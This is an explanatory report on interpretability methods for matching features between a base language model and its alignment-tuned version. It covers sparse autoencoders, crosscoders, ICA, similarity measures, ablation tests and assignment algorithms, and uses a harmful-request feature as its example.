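# Matching Features Between a Base Model and Its Aligned Version

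## Base models, aligned models and the features inside them

Feature matching is a way of studying what alignment training does to a language model. A researcher breaks the internal activity of each of two versions of the model into many simpler components, called features, and then works out which features in one version correspond to which in the other. It is part of a field that interpretability researchers call model diffing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for examining the internals of neural networks, defines model diffing as the search for differences in features or circuits between two models. This includes features that only one model has and features that both models have but use differently.

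A base model is a network that developers have pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Alignment training then adjusts the same weights to produce the aligned version, which behaves like an assistant. This training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Preference optimisation often follows, making the answers that raters preferred more likely. Many developers also add reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well on a numerical reward. Alignment training takes far less computation than pretraining, so many researchers expect it to have limited effects inside the network.

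### A feature for harmful requests

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with its chat-tuned version. They extracted a feature, number 70149, that is active when a user asks for harmful instructions. Related features are narrower, such as 20384, which is inactive on a question about building a bomb but strongly active when a user expresses dislike of French people. Both features were "chat-only", meaning that they help to reconstruct the aligned model's activity but contribute almost nothing to reconstructing the base model's.

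Alignment training may have created feature 70149, or the base model may already have had it and the extraction missed it. The base model might instead have had a similar feature pointing in a slightly different direction, or separate features for bombs, poisons and fraud that alignment training then joined together.

Evidence from other work on what base models do with harmful requests is mixed. *SafeEvo* (2026), a study of how refusal develops over training, found that models with no alignment training already refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) sorted the internal activity that 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts produced into regions of similar activity, then measured the share of harmful prompts that landed in regions with no harmless ones. The share ranged from 2% to 23% across layers in base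 Gemma 2 2B and peaked at 53% in base Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta. After instruction tuning, it peaked at 99% for Gemma and 100% for Llama. So the base models separated some harmful requests from harmless ones, mostly by topic and not at all cleanly.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used OLMo-3, for which its developer, Ai2, publishes checkpoints from both pretraining and alignment training. He computed the direction that separates requests the aligned model refuses from those it complies with, and computed a direction from the same contrast in the base model. The cosine between the two was 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. This is low but about twice what a matched random comparison would give, so the base model had a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Directions for moral content, by contrast,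 had settled by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced refusals in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and proposed an explanation that would fit these results. They hypothesize that pretraining produces features for many distinct categories of harm, and that fine-tuning connects these to general "harmful request" features, which then trigger a refusal. If so, feature 70149 would be a new combination of features that already existed after pretraining. But a refusal rate, a cluster of prompts and a single direction are all coarser than a feature, and none of these researchers looked for the counterpart of feature 70149 itself. Finding it requires features from both models and a way to match them.

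### Activations on the same text

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, keeps a running vector for each token of its input. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, leaving out some normalisation steps,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

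where the attention part $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ moves information between tokens and the part $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ transforms it at each token separately. The vector $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. In Gemma 2 2B it is a list of 2,304 numbers, and Minder and colleagues worked with the activations at layer 13, the middle of the network.

Alignment training changes a model's weights but normally not its architecture. The base and aligned models therefore split a string into the same tokens and produce vectors of the same length for each token at each layer. Running both models on the same text gives a pair of activations, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{aligned}}$, for each token at each layer. Since the input is identical, any difference within a pair comes from the change in weights.

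The features a dictionary finds still depend a good deal on the text used to train it. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, with special marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The base model can process these markers too, but they are rare in ordinary pretraining text. Minder and colleagues used a mixture of web pages and chats, and 40% of the chat-only features they found were active mainly on the markers. With web pages alone, they would probably have missed many of these features. Lindsey and colleagues observed that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data held very few refusal features. This is consistent with refusal features arising during fine-tuning, but a dictionary can also lack a feature because the feature was seldom active on the training text.

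### Sparse autoencoders

The 2,304 numbers in an activation are hard to interpret one at a time, because a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ with $d$ entries into a longer vector $z$ with $m$ entries, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

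$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets many of the entries of $z$ to zero. Each of the $m$ entries corresponds to one feature. $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current token, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. A feature is a direction together with a rule for when it is active, and the full set of $m$ features is the dictionary. A dictionary usually has several times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and often many more. The dictionary that contains feature 70149 has more than 70,000 features for an activation with 2,304 dimensions.

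In its standard form, training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. If the network halved every strength and doubled the length of every decoder column, the second term would halve but the reconstruction would stay the same. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing each decoder column at length one.

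This L1 penalty enforces sparsity, but it is known to also shrink the strengths of features that are present. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$ for each activation, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same budget to a whole batch, keeping the $Bk$ largest entries across $B$ activations, so a complicated token can use more than $k$ features and a simple one fewer. Feature 70149 comes from a BatchTopK dictionary. The choice of sparsity method has a large effect on how many features appear to belong to only one model.

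In this report, "feature" means an element of a dictionary. The loss used to train the dictionary does not measure meaning, so a label such as "harmful requests" is an interpretation that somebody added after looking at examples. Barez and colleagues use "feature" only for a structure whose activation predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on it. An element of a dictionary may or may not meet that definition.

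### Independent component analysis

An older method starts from a different assumption. Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on where it stands:

$$x_1 = a_{11}s_1 + a_{12}s_2, \qquad x_2 = a_{21}s_1 + a_{22}s_2,$$

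or, for any number of signals, $x = As$. Only the recordings $x$ are available. Independent component analysis (ICA) estimates both the mixing matrix $A$ and the sources $s$, on the assumption that the sources are statistically independent. For a language model, $x$ is an activation (minus the average activation), each entry of $s$ is the score of one component, and each column of $A$ is the direction that goes with it.

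The usual algorithm has two steps. The first, whitening, rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so correlations alone cannot identify the right one. The second step therefore looks for the rotation that makes the individual coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. A mixture of independent signals tends to look more Gaussian than the signals themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are the best candidates for unmixed sources. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives a second reason to look for non-Gaussian directions in language models. A direction that means something to a human reader is usually selective, near zero on most tokens and large on a few, which makes it far from Gaussian.

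Ordinary ICA can return at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B, while an SAE may have tens of thousands. ICA optimises for independence between components, whereas an SAE optimises for accurate reconstruction from few active components. ICA scores can be negative, and nothing forces most of them to be exactly zero on a given token. The independence assumption is also questionable for language models because, for example, a feature for harmful requests and a feature for refusing would tend to be active together.

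Early comparisons found that ICA components were no easier to interpret than SAE features. Liu and Han attribute this partly to unstable implementations. Using a version of ICA adapted to language-model activations, they found it competitive with public SAEs at concentrating information about a concept in a few components. It was better at targeted interventions when the number of components was small or moderate. The two methods recovered overlapping but not identical directions, which is some reason to consider both.

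### Why feature numbers carry no meaning

Neither method gives its components a meaningful order. For example, dictionary A might have three features for activations with two entries, and dictionary B might contain the same three features in a different order.

| Position | Direction in A | Strength in A | Direction in B | Strength in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
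| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The strengths are those for the activation (1.6, 0.8). Dictionary A rebuilds it as 1·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). Dictionary B adds up the same terms in another order and gets the same answer. As long as each encoder row moves together with its decoder column, this holds for every possible activation. If $P$ is the matrix that does the reordering, the new strengths are $Pz$, the new decoder is $W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}$, and

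$$W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}Pz = W_{\text{out}}z .$$

Reordering the features changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sum of the strengths, so training does not favor any particular order. The same is true with TopK and BatchTopK, because they select the largest entries regardless of their position in the list.

Yet somebody who compared A and B position by position would find no match, and the two directions at position 1 are at right angles. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use this shuffling argument to explain why independently trained dictionaries need an explicit matching step before anyone can compare them. Three features have only 6 possible orders, but the dictionaries in their main experiment have 32,768 features each. Feature 17 in a dictionary from the base model does not correspond to feature 17 in a dictionary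 from the aligned model unless something in the training procedure made them correspond. ICA components can also be reordered without changing the sum, as can the signs of a component's score and direction if both are flipped together.

### Two routes to a correspondence

One approach is to extract features from each model separately and then match them. The researcher trains one dictionary on base activations and another on aligned activations, chooses a measure of feature similarity, and pairs the features up. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Rumbelow matches her regions through the prompts that produced them, which works even between models with different architectures. Each dictionary has to fit only its own model, and researchers can use dictionaries that others have already published. But separate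 training runs produce partly different features even when the model and the data are the same. If feature 70149 had no partner in a base dictionary, the cause might be alignment training or just a different random starting point.

The other approach builds the correspondence between features into their extraction. The simplest version trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the base model and then feeds it activations from the aligned model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses this method to track one chosen feature of the base dictionary across several differently aligned versions of a model. The feature keeps its identity because there is only one dictionary. However, features missing from that dictionary can't appear, so this design is badly suited to finding new ones. A crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once, avoids that restriction by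 giving every feature one activation strength shared by both models and two decoder directions, one for each model.

Feature 70149 came from a crosscoder, which learns each feature's two directions as a pair, so no matching step was needed. The base model's direction is close to zero, but this does not establish whether the base model had the feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that chat-tuning created from an existing one that now activates on different inputs.

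## When two features count as similar

A researcher could train a separate dictionary on base Gemma 2 2B and search it for a counterpart of feature 70149. Two features can count as similar because they point in the same direction, are active on the same tokens, fit the same written description, or have the same effect on the model's output. A pair may share only one of these properties, so the choice of measure partly affects how many features alignment training appears to have added.

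### Comparing directions

Most studies compare decoder directions. Write $d_i$ for the decoder direction of feature $i$ in one dictionary and $d_j$ for that of feature $j$ in the other. Their cosine is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle d_i, d_j\rangle}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two features equals 1 when their directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The sign matters for SAE features because their strengths are never negative, so features with opposite directions push the activation opposite ways. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) therefore keeps the sign for SAEs, but takes the absolute value for principal components, whose signs are arbitrary. ICA components would need the absolute value too. The study's default cut-off for a match is 0.7, a common choice that allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

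Decoder cosine similarity can be computed from the trained weights alone, without running the model on any text. It doesn't measure when features are active, so two features that add the same vector on entirely different tokens would still count as similar. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) adds that the measure cannot establish whether one feature causally affects another.

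Encoder cosine applies the same formula to the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$. Row $i$ determines how strongly feature $i$ responds to a given activation, so this measure compares what the two features respond to and ignores what they add to the reconstruction. It also ignores the bias, which sets how easily a feature becomes active. In a TopK dictionary, it ignores competition too: a feature with a high score stays at zero if $k$ others score higher. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner by both measures and both cosines are at least 0.7.

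### Comparing activity and descriptions

Another approach is to run text through the models and see whether the two features are active together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]}},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the strengths on the same token and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. It is 0 if the features are never active together and 1 if their strengths are proportional everywhere. An ordinary correlation would first subtract each feature's mean, but for features active on 1% of tokens this changes the result by no more than about 0.01.

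This measure does not use direction, and its value depends on the text. Using five fixed dictionaries for a tiny story-writing model, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the average discrepancy between dictionaries was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. They found no clear difference in three larger models, where the confidence intervals included zero.

Decoder cosine and activation similarity place no constraint on each other, even in a dictionary that reconstructs every activation perfectly. Suppose every activation is a positive multiple of one direction $g$. A dictionary could use one feature for multiples up to 2 and another for larger ones. Both features have direction $g$, so their cosine is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity $\rho$ is 0. Or suppose every activation is a multiple of $g_1 + g_2$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$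 at right angles. If a dictionary has one feature for each of these two directions, the features have cosine 0, but their activations are always proportional, so $\rho$ is 1.

A third way to compare features is by their written explanations. A language model reads passages where a feature is active and describes what they have in common, and a researcher or another model then compares the descriptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) did this for 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs and found that the average similarity of the explanations rose steadily with decoder cosine. Decoder cosine is therefore a reasonable proxy for similarity in meaning on average, though many individual pairs could still be exceptions.

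In one of Paulo and Belrose's examples, a pair of features had a cosine of 0.97, and both explanations described adverbs of frequency such as "often". In a pair at 0.44, one explanation described abbreviations in legal citations and the other just punctuation marks. They chose the low-cosine examples for having one good explanation and one bad one, so these can't be used to estimate how often meanings diverge. The "punctuation marks" explanation scored only 0.49 out of 1 for how well it predicted where its feature was active, which suggests that the explanation may have been inaccurate. Explanations can also be too coarse. Two features for different steps of an addition might both be described as "arithmetic".

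### Comparing effects

To ablate a feature is to subtract its contribution $z_i d_i$ from the activation and run the rest of the model on what remains. If $F$ is the map from this layer to the output, the effect on a token is $e_i = F(h - z_i d_i) - F(h)$. The causal similarity of two features is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\langle e_i, e_j\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2}}.$$

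Suppose the ablations are small and the later layers act on them roughly like one fixed matrix $J$. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the formula then splits into two factors,

$$s_{ij} \approx \rho_{ij}\,\cos(Jd_i, Jd_j).$$

The size of the causal similarity therefore cannot exceed the activation similarity, however well the directions agree. The second factor compares the directions after the later layers have transformed them, which can change the angle between them a lot. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$ have a cosine of 0.98. But if the later layers discard $u$ and keep $v$, removing these two features pushes the output in opposite directions. Perpendicular directions can also have identical effects. These constructed examples don't show how common such pairs are in trained models.

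Causal similarity ignores the overall size of the effects, so a feature with half the influence of its partner can still score 1. It also takes a lot of compute, since every ablation needs another run through the later layers. The definition above is for a single model. $F$ also differs between a base model and an aligned model, so a low score might come from changes in later layers rather than from differences between the features. Running both ablations in one model would avoid this problem but would no longer test how each model uses its own feature.

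### The shared coordinate system

Decoder and encoder cosines make sense only if the entries of an activation play the same roles in both models. Models trained from separate random starts give no such guarantee. Suppose a model stores $h$ and its next layer reads it with a matrix $W$. Another model could store a rotated version, $Rh$, and read it with $WR^{\top}$. Since $R^{\top}R$ is the identity,

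$$WR^{\top}Rh = Wh,$$

and the two models compute the same thing (leaving out details of the normalisation steps). The same feature would have direction $d$ in one and $Rd$ in the other. With 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between random directions is typically around 0.02 in size, so a raw cosine near zero would say nothing about whether the models share a feature.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, prove more generally that, under idealised training, separate runs of a model produce internal representations that approximately agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift. They also show that independent component analysis (ICA) can resolve much of this ambiguity, leaving only the order and signs of the components undetermined.

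A fine-tuned model is different because it starts from the base model's weights. Every layer already reads and writes in the base model's coordinates, and rotating them would require matching changes throughout the network without improving the training loss. Researchers can therefore usually compare directions in a base model and its aligned version without rotating them first. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a study of language models after some of their weights are removed, also compares dictionaries directly, using the cosine similarity between decoder vectors.

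Individual directions can still rotate when the aligned model inherits the base model's coordinate system. Reblitz-Richardson found a 40-degree rotation for moral content, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.77, only a little above the usual cut-off for similarity.

For unrelated models, a researcher can first estimate the rotation between them by running both on the same text and finding the rotation $R$ that minimises $\sum_t \lVert Rh^{A}_t - h^{B}_t\rVert^2$, which is known as the Procrustes problem. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tried this on separately trained copies of small transformers, including Pythia-70m. Dictionaries failed badly when moved from one copy to another, even where decoder directions agreed. With a rotation estimated from one batch of activations, the dictionaries explained between 0.85 and 0.99 of the variance at the internal layers of Pythia-70m.

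### Three hard cases

The measures give different results when alignment training changes one aspect of a feature but not another. The table uses a cut-off of 0.7 for the cosines.

| Measure | Same direction, new triggers | Same triggers, rotated direction | One broad feature, two narrow ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Match | Match up to about 46 degrees | Match with both, if all share a direction |
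| Encoder cosine | Depends on what changed the triggers | Usually falls along with decoder cosine | Varies |
| Activation similarity | No match if the triggers do not overlap | Match | Partial match with each |
| Written explanations | Match only if one description covers both sets of triggers | Match | Related, but not the same |
| Effect of removal | No match if the triggers do not overlap | Depends on the later layers | Partial match with each |

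A base model might use a direction for descriptions of violence in news stories, while the aligned model uses the same direction for users' requests for help with violence. If the encoder row has changed, encoder cosine would detect the change. But the row could also stay the same while the aligned model's earlier layers write the direction on new tokens. Then the encoder and decoder cosines are both 1, and only measures that use text reveal the change. Often the aligned feature will keep its old triggers and gain new ones. If it is active on all the original tokens plus three times as many new ones, at equal strength, activation similarity is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$.

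A feature can also keep the same triggers while its decoder direction rotates. If it rotates by 60 degrees, the decoder cosine is 0.5 and the pair fails the cut-off, even though the two features match perfectly on activation similarity and written explanations. The feature may still have the same effect if fine-tuning also adjusted the later layers to read the new direction, in which case counting it as new would be misleading.

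The third case is hard for any measure that compares one pair at a time. Suppose a broad feature for harmful requests corresponds to two narrow ones, for weapons and fraud, that have the same direction and divide the broad feature's tokens between them. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the activation similarity with each narrow feature is the square root of its share of the broad feature's energy (average squared strength). An even split gives 0.71 for both. A 90/10 split gives 0.95 and 0.32, so the smaller feature looks unrelated even though the broad one covers it completely. In either case, a one-to-one assignment would leave one narrow feature unmatched. If the narrow features also point in different directions, decoder cosine drops too. When $n$ directions at right angles add up in equal parts to the broad one, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with it.

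A related pattern, absorption, is harder to spot. One dictionary may have a feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". In a second dictionary, the L feature may not fire on "lion", and the "lion" feature may carry both contributions instead. If "lion" accounted for 20% of the original L feature's energy, the two L features would still have a high activation similarity of 0.89.

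Suvorikova and colleagues handle such cases by letting a feature partly match several others. Each feature gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy. Their method then moves the weights of one dictionary onto the other, favoring moves between similar features. In one example, two features were both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. So the second feature covered nearly everything the first did and a good deal more, which a single similarity score would not show.

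### Whether matched features have the same effect

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how often features that look alike also act alike. The study used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn a picture into one vector per patch. Li trained five SAEs on the same layer of the same model, differing only in their random seed, and sampled 128 features from each. Li then paired every sampled feature with its match in each of the other four SAEs, using a one-to-one assignment based on the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

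For each pair, Li ablated one feature, separately ablated its match, and compared the changes in the model's output on 500 held-out images. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. Unlike causal similarity, this test penalises a match whose effect has the right direction but the wrong size.

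| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,038 (41%) | 1,301 | 80% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Only 3 pairs with an encoder or decoder cosine of 0.7 or lower passed, all in the second row, the setting Li used to develop the test. High cosines did not guarantee a pass, since between 11% and 41% of pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed, depending on the setting.

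The controls make it unlikely that pairs passed by chance. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. Li also created the "same direction, new triggers" case by copying each SAE and swapping the encoder rows between features while keeping every decoder direction. None of the 640 resulting pairs passed, even though all had a decoder cosine of 1.

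The first two rows of the table differ only in the layer. Moving from layer 11 to layer 6 of DINOv2 cut the number of high-cosine pairs by more than half, and a smaller share of those pairs passed, possibly because a change at layer 6 goes through six more layers before reaching the output, which gives small differences more chance to grow. However, the SAEs at layer 6 also had far more features active at once, about 552 per patch, and had the fewest high-cosine matches. We can't tell these explanations apart using only two layers of one model.

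Feature splitting explains few of the failed matches. Li replaced the single match with a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE, but this produced a good match for at most 11 of the low-cosine pairs in any of the three main settings. So most of these features had no good counterpart in the second SAE, whether a single feature or a combination.

Li also found a cheaper test that gives nearly the same answers. It compares what the two features add at the layer itself, without running the later layers. With decoder directions of length one, the error at that layer is

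$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation similarity and $r$ the ratio of the features' overall strengths. With the same cut-off of 0.25, this predicted the wrong outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each main setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2 it took about a hundredth of a second per pair, against about one second for the full test.

A cut-off of 0.7 is also lenient by this formula. If $c$ and $\rho$ are both 0.7 and the strengths are equal, the error is 1.02, slightly worse than the 1.00 from ablating nothing. With identical triggers and strengths, a pair needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.875 to pass. When Li fitted a rule that predicts passes from the two cosines alone, the best cut-off for decoder cosine was 0.96.

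These results come from image models and from dictionaries trained on one unchanged model, so the percentages may not carry over to base and aligned language models. The check at the layer would be easy to apply to those language models, because it needs only the features' strengths on the same text and a shared coordinate system.

### Comparing contexts by optimal transport

Activation similarity only counts activity on exactly the same tokens. A feature active on "bomb" and another active on "explosive" would score zero, even though the words are related. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) avoid this problem by comparing the kinds of context in which features are active.

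They start by collecting the $K$ tokens on which a feature is strongest and giving each a weight proportional to the feature's strength there. They then represent each token by the model's activation vector at a chosen reference layer. A feature is now a weighted cloud of points, and the distance between two features is the least total cost of moving one cloud onto the other:

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,C_{pq}.$$

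Here $C_{pq}$ is the distance between token $p$ of the first feature and token $q$ of the second, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved between them. Each feature's match is the feature at the smallest distance from it. Multiplying all of a feature's strengths by a constant doesn't change its distance to other features. Cao and colleagues use optimal transport to measure the distance between two individual features, while Suvorikova and colleagues use it to spread features over partners in another dictionary.

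Cao and colleagues matched features between different layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. A language model captioned both features in each of 100 sampled pairs and judged whether the captions were similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs it judged similar.

| Layers matched | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine | Distance between decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
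| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The gains on Gemma are large, but the scoring somewhat favours optimal transport, because the captions and the transport distance are both based on the tokens where a feature is active. When Cao and colleagues instead replaced features with their matches and measured how well the model still predicted text, optimal transport and decoder cosine scored within 1% of each other in every setting.

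A test on addition is more convincing. Cao and colleagues took features from a single layer of Gemma, so that their decoder directions were comparable, and plotted each feature's strength on all 100 sums of two one-digit numbers. The plots showed what each feature responded to, such as a first number of 5. Volunteers then ranked the matches without knowing which method had produced each one, and they ranked the transport matches well above the others.

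Cao and colleagues did not compare a base model with an aligned one. The closest case in their results is probably layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, where the dictionaries describe the running vector and one layer changes it only partly. Optimal transport's small lead over decoder cosine there was within the margin of error, so its advantage for matching a base model with its aligned version may be small. It would be more useful for unrelated models, because it uses the tokens to align features. The optimal transport distance also ignores what a feature adds to the activation, so a feature that kept its triggers while its direction rotated by 90 degrees would still count as a perfect match.

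## Pairing features one to one

A similarity measure gives one number for every combination of a base feature and an aligned feature. To identify which aligned features are new, a researcher also needs a rule for pairing base features with aligned ones. The rule matters when two features have the same best match, as in this example with three base features (A1 to A3) and three aligned features (B1 to B3).

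| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A1 and A2 are both most similar to B1, but in a one-to-one pairing only one of them can have it.

### The assignment problem

Write $S_{ij}$ for the similarity between base feature $i$ and aligned feature $j$, and suppose each dictionary has $n$ features. A one-to-one assignment is a permutation $\pi$ that sends every base feature $i$ to a different aligned feature $\pi(i)$. The assignment problem is to find the permutation with the highest total similarity:

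$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

Greedy pairing can miss the assignment with the highest total similarity. It pairs the two features with the highest similarity in the table, removes both and repeats. Here it pairs A1–B1 at 0.90, then A3–B3 at 0.40, which leaves A2–B2 at 0.30, for a total of 1.60. The best assignment is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with a total of 2.05. Greedy pairing does worse because matching A1 with B1 instead of B2 raises A1's similarity by 0.10 but lowers A2's by 0.55.

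At a threshold of 0.7, B2 counts as new under greedy pairing because its partner is A2, with a similarity of 0.30. Under the best assignment, its partner is A1, with a similarity of 0.80, so it counts as shared. The models and their dictionaries are the same in both cases.

### The Hungarian algorithm

The number of possible assignments for 32,768 features has more than 130,000 digits. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without listing them all. Harold Kuhn published it in 1955 and named it after two Hungarian mathematicians, Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry, whose work he built on.

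The algorithm gives each feature a number called its potential. For any base feature and any aligned feature, their potentials must add up to at least their similarity. An assignment uses every feature exactly once, so its total similarity can't exceed the sum of all the potentials. An assignment that reaches this bound is therefore the best possible.

In the example, the calculation goes as follows:

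1. Each base feature starts with its highest similarity as its potential (0.90, 0.85 and 0.40), and each aligned feature starts at 0. The bound is 2.15. The algorithm may use only "tight" pairs, whose potentials add up to exactly their similarity. These are A1–B1, A2–B1 and A3–B3, which is not enough to pair everything, since A1 and A2 both need B1.
2. The algorithm lowers the potentials of A1 and A2, and raises that of B1, by the smallest amount that makes another pair tight. This amount is 0.10, and the new tight pair is A1–B2. The bound falls to 2.05.
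3. A1 can now move to B2, which frees B1 for A2. Every feature has a partner and the total is 2.05, equal to the bound.

With more features, the algorithm repeats these adjustments until it has paired every feature. Each added pair takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, so the whole calculation takes on the order of $n^3$. Doubling the size of both dictionaries multiplies the time by about eight.

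Memory can be a problem too. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries for Llama 3 8B have about 131,000 features each. The similarity matrix for two dictionaries of that size has about 17 billion entries and takes up about 69 GB at four bytes per entry.

Discarding unlikely pairs first can reduce both requirements. *Matching Observations to Distributions* (2018) did this when matching observations to the distributions that produced them. This cut the running time from order $n^3$ to nearly $n^2$, and the algorithm still found the best assignment with high probability. That guarantee depends on how the observations are generated, so it doesn't automatically apply to features. But a researcher could still keep only the few hundred closest candidates for each feature, since most pairs in a large dictionary have a cosine similarity near zero.

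### Cheaper pairing rules

Nearest-neighbour pairing gives each feature its most similar counterpart, even if another feature already has it. Searching from the aligned model's features shows which of them are new, and searching from the base model's features shows which of them the aligned model has lost. Mutual nearest-neighbour pairing keeps only pairs in which each feature is the other's best match.

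| Rule | Pairs in the example | New aligned features at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, from the aligned side | B1–A1, B2–A1, B3–A3 | B3 |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | A1–B1, A3–B3 | B2, B3 |
| Greedy | A1–B1, A3–B3, A2–B2 | B2, B3 |
| Hungarian | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | B3 |

Leaving ties aside, mutual pairing never finds more shared features than greedy pairing, and greedy pairing never finds more than nearest neighbour. Greedy pairing includes every mutual pair because neither feature has a closer match it could be paired with first. A feature's nearest neighbour is at least as similar to it as its greedy partner, so if the greedy partner is above the threshold, the nearest neighbour is too.

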